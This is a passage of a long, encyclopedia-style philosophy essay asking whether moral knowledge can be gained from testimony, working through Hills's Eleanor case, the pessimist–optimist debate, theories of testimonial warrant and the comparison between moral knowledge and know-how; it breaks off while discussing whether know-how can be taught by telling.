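# Moral Testimony: Can Moral Knowledge Be Learned from Others?

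## The question and why moral testimony looks different

Moral testimony occurs when one person tells another that something is right or wrong, good or bad, and the hearer treats this as a reason to believe it. People learn most of what they know about history, medicine and the weather by being told. Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn moral truths the same way, and whether something has gone wrong when they do. The dispute belongs to both epistemology, the study of knowledge, and ethics, and most of the literature on it dates from after 2000.

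The standard example is Eleanor, whom the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills introduced in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always liked eating meat. Lately she has noticed that it raises moral questions, but she doesn't think them through. A friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor, who knows the friend to be trustworthy and usually right, believes it. Nothing in the story suggests that the friend is mistaken or has an ulterior motive. Many readers still feel that Eleanor has formed her belief in the wrong way.

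Nobody would feel that if she had asked for a street address. Guy Fletcher, in a 2016 case that Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, reprints, puts both kinds of question into one conversation. You have tickets to a boxing match and aren't sure where the stadium is. A friend you meet on the way tells you it is on 21st Street, and you believe her. Then she asks what you are going to see, and when you tell her, she replies that watching boxing is morally wrong. You take her word for that too, and go back to your hotel. The speaker and the hearer are the same throughout, and only the second act of trust seems strange. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean. A person can know a city well and be a poor judge of the ethics of sport, and a reader may quietly doubt the friend on boxing even though the hearer in the story does not.)

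In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) says he relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with it. He then imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions, such as whether the pleasure of eating a steak outweighs the animal's suffering. Relying on this app seems to him a bad idea, even though he grants that moral judgements can be objectively true and that some people know many of the truths. If his reaction is sound, the problem with Google Morals can't simply be that there are no moral facts or that nobody knows them.

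### What counts as deferring

In most of this debate, "knowledge" means propositional knowledge, or knowing that something is the case, such as that the stadium is on 21st Street or that eating meat is wrong. Hills (2013), in the survey *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim *pure moral testimony* when the speaker offers no reasons for it. "It is wrong to eat animals" is pure moral testimony on its own. If the speaker adds that eating animals supports farming practices that cause too much suffering, the testimony is no longer pure, and the hearer has a reason to examine.

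Eleanor's response to her friend's claim is an example of moral deference. She forms a moral belief because another person holds it, without relying on her own view of the reasons. Howell's definition considers what sustains a belief as well as what starts it. If the friend's remark had led Eleanor to think the question through and see for herself what is wrong with eating meat, the remark would have prompted her belief but not sustained it, and Howell would not call that deference. Fileva (2022) observes in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that once a hearer grasps the reasons for herself, the speaker's change of mind is not enough to change hers. By this rough test Eleanor is deferring, because she would have no basis for her belief if her friend recanted.

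Moral advice differs from moral testimony in that the hearer weighs it for herself before accepting it, and Hills treats it as unobjectionable. As Brick points out, she has no complaint about talking a moral question over with a friend; she objects to Eleanor relying on her friend's verdict instead of weighing the question herself. So the debate is not about whether people should discuss morality or change their minds after a conversation.

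Howell also distinguishes deference in action from deference in belief, which is his subject. He might always wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming any belief about whether it looks best, and that would be deference only in action. He adds that one can defer to oneself. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to think his wife's name was Lanie should probably take his former self's word for it. If instead he has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion wrong, it seems problematic for him simply to readopt the view. No second person is involved, and a worry about being manipulated would be far-fetched. So if the two amnesia cases really do differ, submission to other people can't be the only thing that bothers us about Eleanor.

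### Moral verdicts and the facts behind them

Meat is an awkward example in one respect, because whether it is wrong to eat animals depends partly on two non-moral questions: whether they can suffer and what happens to markets when people abstain. If Eleanor's friend is a biologist, Eleanor may be relying on her friend's knowledge of biology. Hills assumes no one disputes that, other things being equal, it is proper to trust a friend on whether animals can suffer. When a hearer adopts a moral belief on someone's word only because that person knows much more about the non-moral facts, Howell calls it *empirical* moral deference and Fileva calls it *impure*.

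Even when no non-moral facts are in question, some cases of moral deference are more troubling than others. Howell imagines a man who asks a priest whether to lie to his parents when they ask if they were good parents. The man believes that lying is wrong and that he should honour his father and mother, but he can't tell which matters more here. The priest works out the answer from values the man already has. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if the man doesn't know which of his values the priest is using. He finds it most troubling when a person asks the priest what is right and comes away with a value he never held before.

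The wording of the claim matters too. In *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, Jones and Schroeter (2014) find the sense of oddity weaker when the speaker says that an act is wrong because it is *unjust* than when she says only that it is wrong. "Unjust" tells the hearer something about what sort of wrong it is. The strongest reaction therefore comes from rather special cases, in which the speaker gives a verdict without reasons, no facts are in dispute, and the value is new to the hearer. Much everyday reliance on other people's moral views is probably more mixed, and intuitions about Eleanor may not fully apply to it.

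### The puzzle of pure moral testimony

Philosophers often describe the problem as an asymmetry: why should it be odd to trust moral testimony when it isn't odd to trust other testimony? Hills thinks it unwise to lean on that contrast, because testimony about art raises similar doubts. (It seems strange to declare a painting beautiful on a critic's word.) She frames the puzzle around what the hearer stands to gain. How can it be unacceptable, or even peculiar, to trust moral testimony if by doing so you could gain knowledge? Her puzzle rests on three assumptions:

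1. There is such a thing as moral knowledge.
2. A hearer can gain it by trusting moral testimony.
3. Knowledge is always worth having, at least when it concerns truths that matter.

If all of these assumptions are true, Eleanor has acquired something valuable by a method that works. Someone who still thinks she did badly has to reject one of them or find a drawback that the assumptions leave out.

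Hills gives two reasons why denying that there is moral knowledge does not explain why moral testimony seems different. First, even without moral knowledge, testimony might pass on true or better-supported beliefs, so the sceptic must also deny that any moral view is truer or better supported than another. Second, someone who denied that should presumably stop making moral judgements, but people who balk at deference keep making them. They think it important to make up their own minds, which is odd if there is nothing to get right.

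A related explanation is that moral judgements merely express the speaker's attitudes, or are true only relative to each person. Eleanor would then seem to have no reason to adopt her friend's judgements. Hills concedes that crude versions of these theories easily explain the oddity. But defenders of more sophisticated versions try to justify talk of moral truth and moral knowledge, and if they succeed, they too must explain why one person can't pass that knowledge on to another.

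Assuming there is moral knowledge, we can ask three questions about learning it from others. Can testimony give a hearer moral knowledge? If it can, does it give her everything one would want from a moral belief? And whatever the answer to the second question, should she sometimes defer to others on moral matters?

One can consistently answer the three questions yes, no and yes. Howell reports that few people defend the view that deference can never give moral knowledge. Much of the disagreement is about what else might be missing, and Hills's candidate is an understanding of *why* the claim is true. On the separate question of whether to defer, Howell holds that it would be better, other things equal, to reach a moral belief without deferring, but allows that the risk of doing something impermissible might almost always outweigh this. Even if Eleanor's belief is second-rate in some way,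 she could still be right to adopt it if the alternative was to go on doing wrong while she made up her mind.

### Pessimists and optimists

Brick credits the names for the two sides to a 2007 paper by Robert Hopkins. *Pessimism* is the view that moral deference is defective in a way that ordinary factual deference is not. *Optimism* is the view that moral deference to a reliable source is no more defective than any other kind of deference.

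Pessimists disagree about how bad moral deference is and what is wrong with it. According to Hills, it may be unacceptable or merely less than ideal, and the reasons against it may be moral, epistemic or both. Roger Crisp's *Moral testimony pessimism* (2014) defends the view that relying on moral testimony is *pro tanto* bad, meaning that there is something to be said against it, which other considerations can outweigh. Fileva proposes a moderate version, on which there is a presumption against moral deference, so that one needs a reason to defer in a given case, but no parallel presumption against outsourcing other kinds of reasoning. For example, you can let a companion work out the tip in a restaurant merely because it is convenient, but convenience doesn't justify letting her settle a moral question for you, at least not before you have tried to settle it yourself.

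This moderate pessimism is much easier to defend than a ban, and it claims much less. As Fileva says, it is compatible with many cases in which deference is appropriate or even required. An optimist therefore can't refute it by producing such a case, and has to challenge the presumption or the asymmetry instead.

Some optimists challenge the asymmetry and try to explain away the feeling that moral testimony is special. Others, as Brick describes them, accept a difference but deny that it makes trusting moral testimony wrong. Ulf Hlobil, in *Why you cannot make people better by telling them what is good* (2020), states the optimists' position more forcefully, as the claim that, other things being equal, we *ought* to accept trustworthy pure moral testimony and act on it.

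Both sides usually excuse some people who defer to others on moral questions. Howell says that young children have to defer if they are to become moral agents at all, and he thinks a sociopath should often defer too. Hills also allows it for adults who have good reason to think their own judgement is too biased or flawed, and Fileva allows it for people who are very drunk. The two sides still disagree about adults with ordinary judgement and time to think. In her 2009 article, Hills says that someone who has grown up and can think about moral questions has strong reasons to do so, and that "refusing to do so is unacceptable" (quoted in Zhuang's *Moral testimony*). In her 2013 survey, she concludes more mildly that trusting moral testimony is typically less than morally ideal, though not always unacceptable.

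### Kant and Anscombe

Philosophers were suspicious of moral deference long before the example of Eleanor. Hills traces this suspicion mainly to Immanuel Kant, who held that the moral law is autonomous, meaning that each rational person must give it to herself. She also cites Bernard Williams, a philosopher outside the Kantian tradition who found the very idea of trusting moral testimony ridiculous.

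G. E. M. Anscombe argued against the Kantian picture in "Authority in Morals" (1962). *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, a recent study of the paper, sets out the problem she began with. Someone has to teach children morals, so parents and teachers seem to have a right to be believed. But they get morals wrong, and it is hard to see how they can have this right when what they say may be false. Anscombe thought teachers were fallible in other subjects too. She saw a deeper source of resistance in the idea, which she attributed to Kant, that a person must formulate her morality for herself.

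Her reply compares conscience with memory. I can't judge anything about the past without relying on my own memory, but it would be foolish to treat my memory as infallible and not check it against what others say and write. In the same way, a person has to rely to some extent on her own conscience, but it doesn't follow that she should listen to nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* reports her view that different people have grasped different parts of the moral law, so a person can reasonably accept a moral truth from someone else without having worked it out herself. Someone is still "his own pilot" when he decides to trust a moral teacher and acts on what he hears.

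She qualified this by saying that moral truths can always in principle be known without trusting anybody, and that learning morals, like learning mathematics, requires the pupil to do more than accept what the teacher says.

Anscombe's reply works well against the charge that people who defer escape responsibility, because Eleanor decided whom to believe and can be asked to answer for that decision. The reply is less effective against the suspicion that Eleanor is missing something, since a person can take full responsibility for a belief and have no idea why it is true. Later pessimists such as Hills rely mostly on this second objection.

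### What different kinds of evidence can show

Brick observes that arguments about moral testimony usually start from how a case *seems* and move to whether anything really is wrong. Surveys can test the starting point by showing whether people who have never read this philosophy also think less of Eleanor, and what they dislike about her, but they can't show that the dislike is warranted. Andreas Mogensen, for instance, explains the reaction by our attachment to being true to ourselves, an ideal he thinks would not survive serious scrutiny. If surveys confirmed his explanation of the psychology, he would count that in favour of optimism, while someone who admired the ideal could take the same data as support for pessimism.

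Experiments in which people receive moral advice measure whether they change their answers, by how much, and for whom. The results bear on how far people can be led, for good or ill. Whether a hearer is *justified* in believing what she is told is a matter for argument, and many of the arguments are weakened by their reliance on reactions to a handful of short stories. Someone might disapprove of Eleanor on a questionnaire and take a friend's word on a moral question the same evening, and neither response would settle whether the friend's word had given them knowledge.

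## Whether moral knowledge can pass from speaker to hearer

Suppose eating meat is wrong and Eleanor's friend knows it. Whether the friend's word is enough for Eleanor to know it too depends partly on what it takes to know anything on someone's word. Epistemologists have two main theories of this.

### Two theories of testimony

According to *reductionism*, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has evidence of the speaker's reliability that doesn't rest on the speaker's own word. The name comes from the idea that any support testimony gives reduces to the support of perception, memory and inference. Philosophers usually trace this view to David Hume. According to *non-reductionism*, trust is justified by default, and the hearer needs evidence only if she has some reason for doubt. Philosophers usually trace this view to Thomas Reid.

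On the reductionist theory, Eleanor gets from her friend's remark to knowledge like this:

1. Her friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor understands the remark.
2. Eleanor has evidence that her friend is usually right about such things. Perhaps the friend once told her that a joke at a colleague's expense was cruel, and Eleanor, who had laughed at it, later came to agree.
3. From this record she infers that her friend is probably right this time too.
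4. She believes that eating meat is wrong, and the record justifies her belief. Since the claim is true and her friend knows it, Eleanor now knows it as well.

On the non-reductionist theory, Eleanor doesn't need steps 2 and 3. Once she understands the remark, she has a reason to accept it, and she only has to stay alert to *defeaters*, which are considerations that would cancel that reason. Her friend might be joking, or might have been badly wrong about similar questions before. Other people who seem just as sensible might disagree. If Eleanor has no defeater, she is justified in believing her friend, and she again comes to know what her friend knows.

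No step in either theory depends on the remark being about morality. Both theories apply in the same way to a remark such as "the stadium is on 21st Street."

Step 2 seems the most doubtful, because Eleanor can check her friend's directions by walking to 21st Street, but can check her friend's moral verdicts only against other moral verdicts, mostly her own. McGrath (2023) accepts that we typically lack the independent basis for recognising moral expertise that we have in many other fields. This makes good moral judges harder to identify, but it doesn't show that reductionism rules out moral testimony, because reductionists don't usually ask for evidence from outside the subject. Someone who checks a historian's claims about 1848 relies on other things she knows about 1848, and Eleanor can likewise rely on the moral truths she already knows. Requiring purely non-moral evidence of her friend's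 moral reliability would hold moral testimony to a higher standard than testimony about history.

### The no difference thesis

In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, the philosopher Paddy Jane McShane (2019) uses this observation to defend what she calls the No Difference Thesis, that there is no difference in principle between how moral and non-moral testimony transmit epistemic warrant. (Warrant is the support that justifies a belief and helps to make it knowledge.) Her main argument is that all the major current theories of testimonial warrant, reductionist and non-reductionist, support the thesis, so we should accept it unless someone finds something wrong with it. She then argues that five attempts by pessimists to undermine the thesis fail.

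McShane's opponents are *epistemic* pessimists, who think that moral testimony fails to transmit warrant in the way that other testimony does. Many pessimists don't hold this view. Howell, for example, accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring but objects to what deference does to their character, so he could agree with everything McShane says about warrant.

The theories' agreement may not count for much, since most of the people who developed them were presumably thinking of street addresses and eyewitness reports, and it is not surprising that none of the theories has a special condition for morality. A pessimist can say that the theories are incomplete, but then she has to name the missing condition. If it applies to all testimony, she has to show that moral testimony regularly fails it. If it applies only to moral testimony, she has to explain why. I think it is fair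 to put the burden of proof on her, though this means that the thesis is only as secure as the replies to particular objections.

The words "in principle" also limit McShane's thesis considerably. It would still be true if trustworthy speakers were scarce or hard to recognise, making moral testimony much less dependable in practice.

Hills discusses three conditions that might support the pessimist. One is that moral knowledge is know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and so is hard to convey in words. Hills answers that at least some of it is propositional. Another is that moral experts are hard to find and often disagree. Hills answers that Eleanor only needs someone who is right about this moral question, not about every one. She adds that general doubts about the reliability of moral judgement apply to Eleanor's own judgement too, so they can't explain why Eleanor should prefer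 it to her friend's. The third condition is the most serious, because if it held, pure moral testimony could never give knowledge, however good the speaker.

### Must you know why a moral claim is true?

The argument, as Hills presents it, goes like this:

1. To know a moral proposition, you have to understand it.
2. To understand it, you need access to the reasons why it is true.
3. Pure moral testimony doesn't give you those reasons.
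4. So pure moral testimony can't give you moral knowledge.

Hills rejects the second premise. She argues that a person can understand what someone means by "that remark was unkind" without knowing why it is true. Suppose Eleanor left a dinner early and a friend tells her the next day that Tom said something unkind to his sister. Eleanor understands the claim and can infer that Tom probably owes his sister an apology, even though she has no idea what he said. Hills finds it very implausible that understanding a proposition generally requires access to the reasons for it, and she sees no reason to think that morality is different.

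This reply works because "understand" can mean grasping *what* a claim means or grasping *why* it is true, and only the first is plausibly necessary for believing the claim. A pessimist could drop the appeal to understanding and simply assert, without further explanation, that nobody knows a moral truth unless she appreciates why it is true.

McGrath (2019), in *Moral Knowledge*, reports that many have thought "full-fledged" moral knowledge requires something like knowing why the moral claim is true, and she argues against them. She assumes that the standards for moral knowledge don't materially differ from the standards for knowledge in general, though the sources can differ, as when we learn mathematics but not geography by reasoning alone. In both subjects, a belief might count as knowledge because it is reliable enough, or because the believer couldn't easily have been wrong, and neither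 condition requires knowing why the belief is true. Most people know that aspirin relieves headaches but can't explain how. McGrath thinks that even a moral sceptic should accept the same standards everywhere, since the claim that we have no moral knowledge would be much less interesting if it only meant that we fall short of a more demanding standard that we apply to nothing else.

McGrath also gives an account of where moral knowledge comes from, the Moral Inheritance View. People naturally tend to adopt the beliefs of those around them and the beliefs that common practices presuppose. She holds that they can acquire full moral knowledge this way before they can reason critically about any of it. A person can therefore know a moral view is true without being able to cite the reasons for it.

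Part of McGrath's case for this comes from *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Many moral philosophers think moral inquiry should work this way. McGrath points out that someone can apply the method impeccably and still reason badly about morality, because the result depends on the judgements she starts with. The more promising version of the method starts from judgements that are already known or at least justified. But then the method can't be the source of our first moral knowledge, and upbringing is an obvious alternative.

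A pessimist might reply that children start with true moral *beliefs*, which become knowledge only when they learn to see the reasons. The Moral Inheritance View doesn't strictly refute this reply, but the reply awkwardly implies that a seven-year-old who has learned from her parents that it is wrong to tease her stammering classmate doesn't know that it is wrong. If she teases him anyway, her parents will probably say that she knew better, without first asking her to explain what is wrong with teasing.

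It is also unclear how much of the "why" a person would need to grasp. In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Timothy Williamson (2022) imagines reading in reliable news reports that someone has poisoned a man called Alex, and judging that this was wrong. On one view, the judgement must come from a general premise that all acts of a certain kind are wrong, where the kind is described in non-moral terms. Williamson objects that any premise simple enough for ordinary people to use will probably have exceptions (it would not have been wrong to poison Hitler in 1939), and that we are typically more confident about Alex than about the premise. If moral knowledge required knowing why an act is wrong, and that meant knowing an exceptionless principle that condemns it, hardly anybody would know that poisoning Alex was wrong. The requirement would rule out most first-hand moral knowledge as well as the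 second-hand kind.

The pessimist would do better with a weaker requirement, perhaps that the knower can point to *some* feature of the act that counts against it. People who read about Alex can do that, but Eleanor can't. Another of Williamson's examples makes even this requirement look too strict. A trusted colleague says that she saw a job candidate behave in a morally obnoxious way, but that confidentiality prevents her from explaining what he did. Williamson expects that many of us would take her word for it. If she is right and is as trustworthy as she seems, it would be strange to insist that the rest of the hiring committee don't know that the candidate behaved badly just because they can't name any feature of what he did.

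This isn't a case of *pure* moral deference, because the colleague knows non-moral facts that the committee doesn't. That doesn't matter here, because the requirement was that the knower have access to the grounds, and the committee has none. Williamson also gives a purer case, in which a man explains all the relevant circumstances of a moral problem to an adviser and asks what he ought to do. He plans to accept the answer because he fears that self-interest will distort his own judgement, whereas the adviser has nothing at stake. The man has independent evidence that the adviser is better placed to judge, so even a reductionist should be satisfied.

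Hills cites Philip Nickel in connection with the requirement to know the reasons, but in *Moral Testimony and its Authority* (2001) Nickel applies it to actions. He argues that a person's actions are morally good only if she bases them on a recognition of the moral reasons for and against them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains the resulting problem with testimony as a demand that we grasp why a moral proposition is true, not merely know it. A person can fail to meet this demand and still know the proposition, so even if Nickel is right about what good action requires, Eleanor could still know that eating meat is wrong.

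### If she had grown up somewhere else

A different worry applies to anyone who gets moral beliefs from other people. If you had grown up in a society that approved of slavery, you would probably have believed that slavery was acceptable. Since absorbing what others say could have led you to either view, it is unclear how it can give you knowledge.

Williamson replies that if you had grown up in a society that was certain the earth is flat, you would have believed that, yet nobody concludes that you don't know the earth is round. On his account, knowledge requires *safety*, meaning that you don't believe something false in any situation sufficiently similar to your own, and the flat-earth society is too different from ours to count. Critics will say that our beliefs about the earth rest on genuine expertise and the flat-earthers' beliefs on fake expertise. Williamson responds that this argument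 uses our *knowledge* that the earth is round to dismiss the flat-earth society. Someone who thinks we know that slavery is wrong can dismiss the slavery-tolerant society in the same way.

This shows that the general worry is no more damaging to moral knowledge than to any other knowledge we get from our upbringing. It doesn't show that every true moral belief picked up from others is safe. An American in 1850 who had heard from her minister that slavery was wrong could easily have heard the opposite from the minister in the next town. Eleanor is in a similar position, since plenty of decent people eat meat. If she would have believed whichever friend happened to sit next to her, she was lucky. If she trusts this particular friend because of her friend's record, and the friend wouldn't easily have reached a different view, her belief is much safer. The same goes for someone asking for directions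 in a town where half the residents are confused about the streets.

### McGrath's puzzle for moral realism

If moral knowledge can pass from one person to another, the feeling that Eleanor has done something odd still needs an explanation. McGrath made this into a challenge to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts and that they don't depend on what anyone believes or prefers, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there is "a domain of deep and unobvious moral facts", we should expect some people to be better than others at discovering them. Deferring to those people should then seem no stranger than deferring to a scientist or a geographer. A later paper, *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, sets out the argument in three premises:

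1. If moral realism is true, some people are moral experts.
2. If such people exist, there is nothing suspicious about deferring to them.
3. Yet deferring to someone about morality seems suspicious.

The conclusion is that moral realism is false. McGrath limits the third premise to cases in which both people have the same non-moral information and neither is more biased, tired or drunk than the other. It isn't odd for John to ask Stephanie which charity saves the most lives per dollar, or to let her suggest a grade for an essay by a student who has annoyed him all term, but it is odd for him to slap a philosopher at a colloquium and defend himself only by saying that Stephanie told him it was permissible.

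The oddity may come from controversy, since many people dispute the ethics of meat but nobody disputes the location of Tartu. The paper replies that it would also seem strange for a man called Dave to take someone's word that torturing babies is wrong, which isn't controversial. But surely the disturbing thing about Dave is that he needed to ask. According to Hills, Paulina Sliwa says that in examples involving ignorance of basic moral truths, the ignorance is troubling, but there is nothing wrong with curing it by trusting someone. Dave's example gives us no reason to deny that he knows the answer once he has it.

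The argument also has a gap, because deference can *seem* suspicious when it isn't. A realist can accept all three premises if she can explain why it seems that way, so the argument doesn't refute her. McGrath aimed to show how formidable the puzzle is. She didn't claim to have settled it, but the response she found most promising is that someone who merely defers can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. The hearer can be worse off as an agent in this way while knowing exactly what she ought to do. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, an August talk at the Australian National University, McGrath (2026) supposes that any source of non-moral knowledge can also be a source of moral knowledge, and asks what else could explain the unease.

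### Who else faces the puzzle

Some constructivists, like realists, have to answer McGrath. Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on agents' practical commitments and not on independent facts. If those commitments vary from person to person, the truths may too, which would explain why John shouldn't simply adopt Stephanie's moral views. But Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, argues that anyone who acts at all is committed to the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, so an act that violates it is wrong from everybody's standpoint. McGrath thought that Korsgaard's theory escaped the puzzle. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that it doesn't, because deference is puzzling because moral questions have answers that don't depend on whom you ask, and Korsgaard accepts that they have such answers. The puzzle even arises for theories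 on which only some moral questions have such answers.

This is also why, as Hills noted, the more sophisticated theories on which moral judgements express attitudes don't avoid the problem. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* describes a related problem for cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs. Beliefs characteristically respond to testimony that the believer regards as good evidence. If moral judgements *shouldn't* respond to it, perhaps they aren't beliefs. An optimist can reply that since moral judgements are beliefs, they should respond to good testimony as other beliefs do.

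The peer paper offers the only explanation of the oddity considered so far that finds an epistemic fault in the hearer. Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. The paper argues that McGrath's restrictions almost guarantee that John and Stephanie are peers. McGrath's critic of realism can't reply that Stephanie has extra moral evidence, because that would concede that there are moral facts. It is irrational to defer *completely* to a peer on any subject. Even philosophers who think we should revise our view when a peer disagrees with us recommend meeting her halfway or suspending judgement, not adopting her view outright.

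If this is right, John does make an epistemic mistake, but he would make the same mistake if he deferred to an equally ill-informed friend about geography, so his case doesn't undermine McShane's thesis. The diagnosis also doesn't obviously apply to Eleanor. She hasn't thought about the ethics of meat, and if her friend has, they aren't equally familiar with the arguments and so aren't peers on this question.

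So I don't see a good reason to deny that a speaker can pass on knowledge that an act is wrong, if there is any such knowledge. The speaker has to have it, and the hearer has to meet whatever standard applies to trusting people about other things. Eating meat is a difficult example because so many reasonable people disagree about it, and that disagreement may be a defeater that Eleanor can't ignore. If her friend had told her instead that it was wrong to laugh at the waiter's accent, and Eleanor had simply believed her, it would be hard to deny that Eleanor knew it.

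## The comparison with riding a bicycle

Eleanor can know on her friend's word that it was wrong to laugh at the waiter's accent, and still be no better at treating waiters well. She may be like someone who has read a manual on cycling but has never sat on a bicycle. One argument against moral testimony builds on this resemblance:

1. Moral knowledge is know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle.
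2. Nobody can gain know-how just by being told something.
3. So nobody can gain moral knowledge just by being told something.

Hills connects the idea with Robert Hopkins's 2007 paper on moral testimony. Hopkins discusses arguments of this type but isn't persuaded that moral knowledge can't pass from one person to another. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes him as writing that "general epistemic considerations present no obstacle to learning from moral testimony." In his view, testimony can make moral knowledge available, but some further norm forbids us to use it.

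Hills agrees that it is hard to learn to swim or ride a bicycle from an explanation, and that acting well partly depends on know-how, since you need to know how to be kind rather than patronising. But she denies that the first premise holds for all moral knowledge. She knows *that* she should be kind and not patronising, and she asks why she couldn't have learned that from someone else.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only as strong as its premises. If only some moral knowledge is know-how, the argument shows at most that some moral knowledge cannot be gained from testimony. And if know-how is merely difficult to gain from testimony, the argument shows only that moral knowledge is difficult to gain that way too.

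### Comforting a bereaved friend

Suppose Ruth's husband has died and Eleanor is going to see her this evening. Eleanor means well, but she tends to give people advice. Her sister, who is good at this sort of visit, tells her to be kind to Ruth and not to patronise her. There are three things Eleanor might know about the visit.

She might know *that* she should be kind and not patronising. Her sister has just told her so, and if the previous section was right about testimony, being told can be enough for knowledge.

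Eleanor might know why a visitor shouldn't lecture Ruth on the stages of grief. Ruth is in pain, and lecturing her would imply that she can't manage her own feelings. Eleanor's sister can tell her this as well, though Eleanor might be able to repeat the explanation without seeing what else it rules out.

Finally, Eleanor might know *how* to be kind to Ruth without patronising her. To do that, she has to notice when Ruth changes the subject because she has had enough, sense which questions about the funeral would help and which would pry, and say she is sorry without making Ruth comfort her. Eleanor's sister can describe all of this over the phone, but she may still get it wrong an hour later.

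A person can have some of this knowledge without the rest. The sister may be very good with grieving people but have little to say about what makes her good. A man who has written perceptively about grief may know what to do and why, and still do very badly in Ruth's kitchen. Brogaard (2012) imagines a similar case in *Knowledge-How*. Tim, a philosophy professor, prepares for a skiing holiday by studying two books for beginners. He knows that he should bring the tips of his skis together to slow down and move his head towards the tip of his right ski to turn right, but when he arrives at the resort he finds that he doesn't know how to ski.

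### Is moral knowledge a skill?

Philosophers who take the first premise seriously often compare morality with language. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, describes this as one of several models of moral knowledge; others compare it to perception, mathematics or science. On the language model, moral knowledge is largely a broad range of abilities that show in how a person acts and feels. A person can respond with courage without knowing that anything else would be cowardice, just as people can speak grammatically without knowing that the alternatives are ungrammatical. Sayre-McCord reports that most people think moral knowledge, if there is any, is largely knowing how to respond to one's circumstances.

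He gives two reasons why it can't consist only in that. The first is that many people think morality requires us to do what is right *because* we recognise that it is right, which seems to involve knowing that it is. One could dispute this, since someone who visits Ruth simply because Ruth is suffering seems to act well whether or not she also thinks it is her duty.

His second reason is harder to avoid. If we say that some people know how to act morally and others don't, we are already judging some abilities to be better than others. A swindler who befriends widows for their money may be as good as Eleanor's sister at sensing when Ruth wants to talk and when she wants quiet. To say that the sister's skill is part of her moral knowledge and the swindler's is a tool of his trade, we have to know that her use of it is good and his is bad, which no one would learn by getting better at comforting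 people.

In an earlier paper (1996), Sayre-McCord wrote that moral knowledge is "as much a matter of knowing how" as of knowing that. Cath, in *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How*, quotes this remark alongside Julia Annas's 2001 claim that moral knowledge is practical, because it is knowledge of what to do and often results in doing it. Annas was arguing against moral scepticism. When a pipe leaks, you might doubt that the plumber you've found is any good, but it would be absurd to hesitate because you doubt that plumbing knowledge exists. If moral knowledge is practical in the same way, general doubts about whether anyone has it seem equally absurd.

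But knowledge can be practical either because it is about what to do or because it consists in being able to do it. If a neighbour tells you to turn off the water at the tap under the stairs, you know what to do about the leak because she told you. Testimony could supply moral knowledge that is practical only in this first way. The first premise needs moral knowledge to be an ability, like a plumber's skill. Annas's examples suggest that she had this in mind, and it is a plausible description of what Eleanor's sister has, but a much less plausible one of what Eleanor learned when her friend told her that eating meat is wrong.

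### Ryle and the intellectualists

The second premise usually comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that know-how is not a kind of propositional knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a common reading of Ryle, on which knowing how to do something is having an ability, or a set of dispositions to act intelligently.

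Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, you first had to consider some truth about how to do it. Considering a truth is also something people do intelligently or stupidly. So to consider it intelligently you would first have to consider another truth, and so on, and you would never act. Ryle concluded that we can't define knowing how in terms of knowing that. He also thought we acquire them differently: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." If know-how is an ability and words convey only truths, the second premise seems very natural.

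The standard reply to the regress, which goes back to Carl Ginet in 1975, is that people often use what they know without considering it. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door. Her action shows she knows the door opens that way, but she doesn't have to formulate the thought. So even if know-how were propositional knowledge, a person could use it without first contemplating anything.

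In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended this view, which philosophers call *intellectualism*. On their account, you know how to juggle if there is some way of juggling that you know to be a way for *you* to juggle. One motivation is grammatical. "Mary knows how to juggle" looks much like "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and Mary knows where to find one if she knows a true answer to the question of where to find one. It is natural to think that she likewise knows how to juggle if she knows a true answer to the question of how to juggle.

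Tim is an obvious problem for intellectualism, since he seemed to know the relevant truths about skiing before his holiday. Stanley and Williamson reply that he didn't know them under a *practical mode of presentation*, a way of thinking about skiing that he gained only when he learned to ski. Critics object that this notion is obscure, or that it presupposes the know-how it is supposed to explain.

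Ryle's view has problems too. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she absent-mindedly taps the packet, and the tapping annoys him. She can annoy him whenever she tries, but she doesn't know how to, so having an ability isn't enough for know-how. Brogaard argues that it isn't necessary either, because an Olympic figure skater may know how to perform a quintuple salchow, a jump she can't do.

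We don't have to settle this dispute to assess the argument about morality. Hills points out that even philosophers who think know-how is propositional accept that it is hard to transmit by testimony, so intellectualism on its own doesn't refute the second premise. Ryle's view doesn't establish the premise either, because hearing the right sentence might sometimes be all a person needs to become able to do something.

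### Juggling, directions and knots

Cath credits Hawley's 2010 work with the first extended discussion of testimony and know-how. Hawley observed that practical knowledge often requires hands-on experience, that people who know how to do something can't always teach it, and that people who can't do something can sometimes teach others to do it. She said that books and lectures don't *always* give practical knowledge, which leaves open that they sometimes do.

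Ted Poston made a stronger case in 2016 by comparing two inferences. Cath gives this version of the first:

- Stephanie knows how to juggle.
- Stephanie tells Hannah how to juggle.
- So Hannah knows how to juggle.

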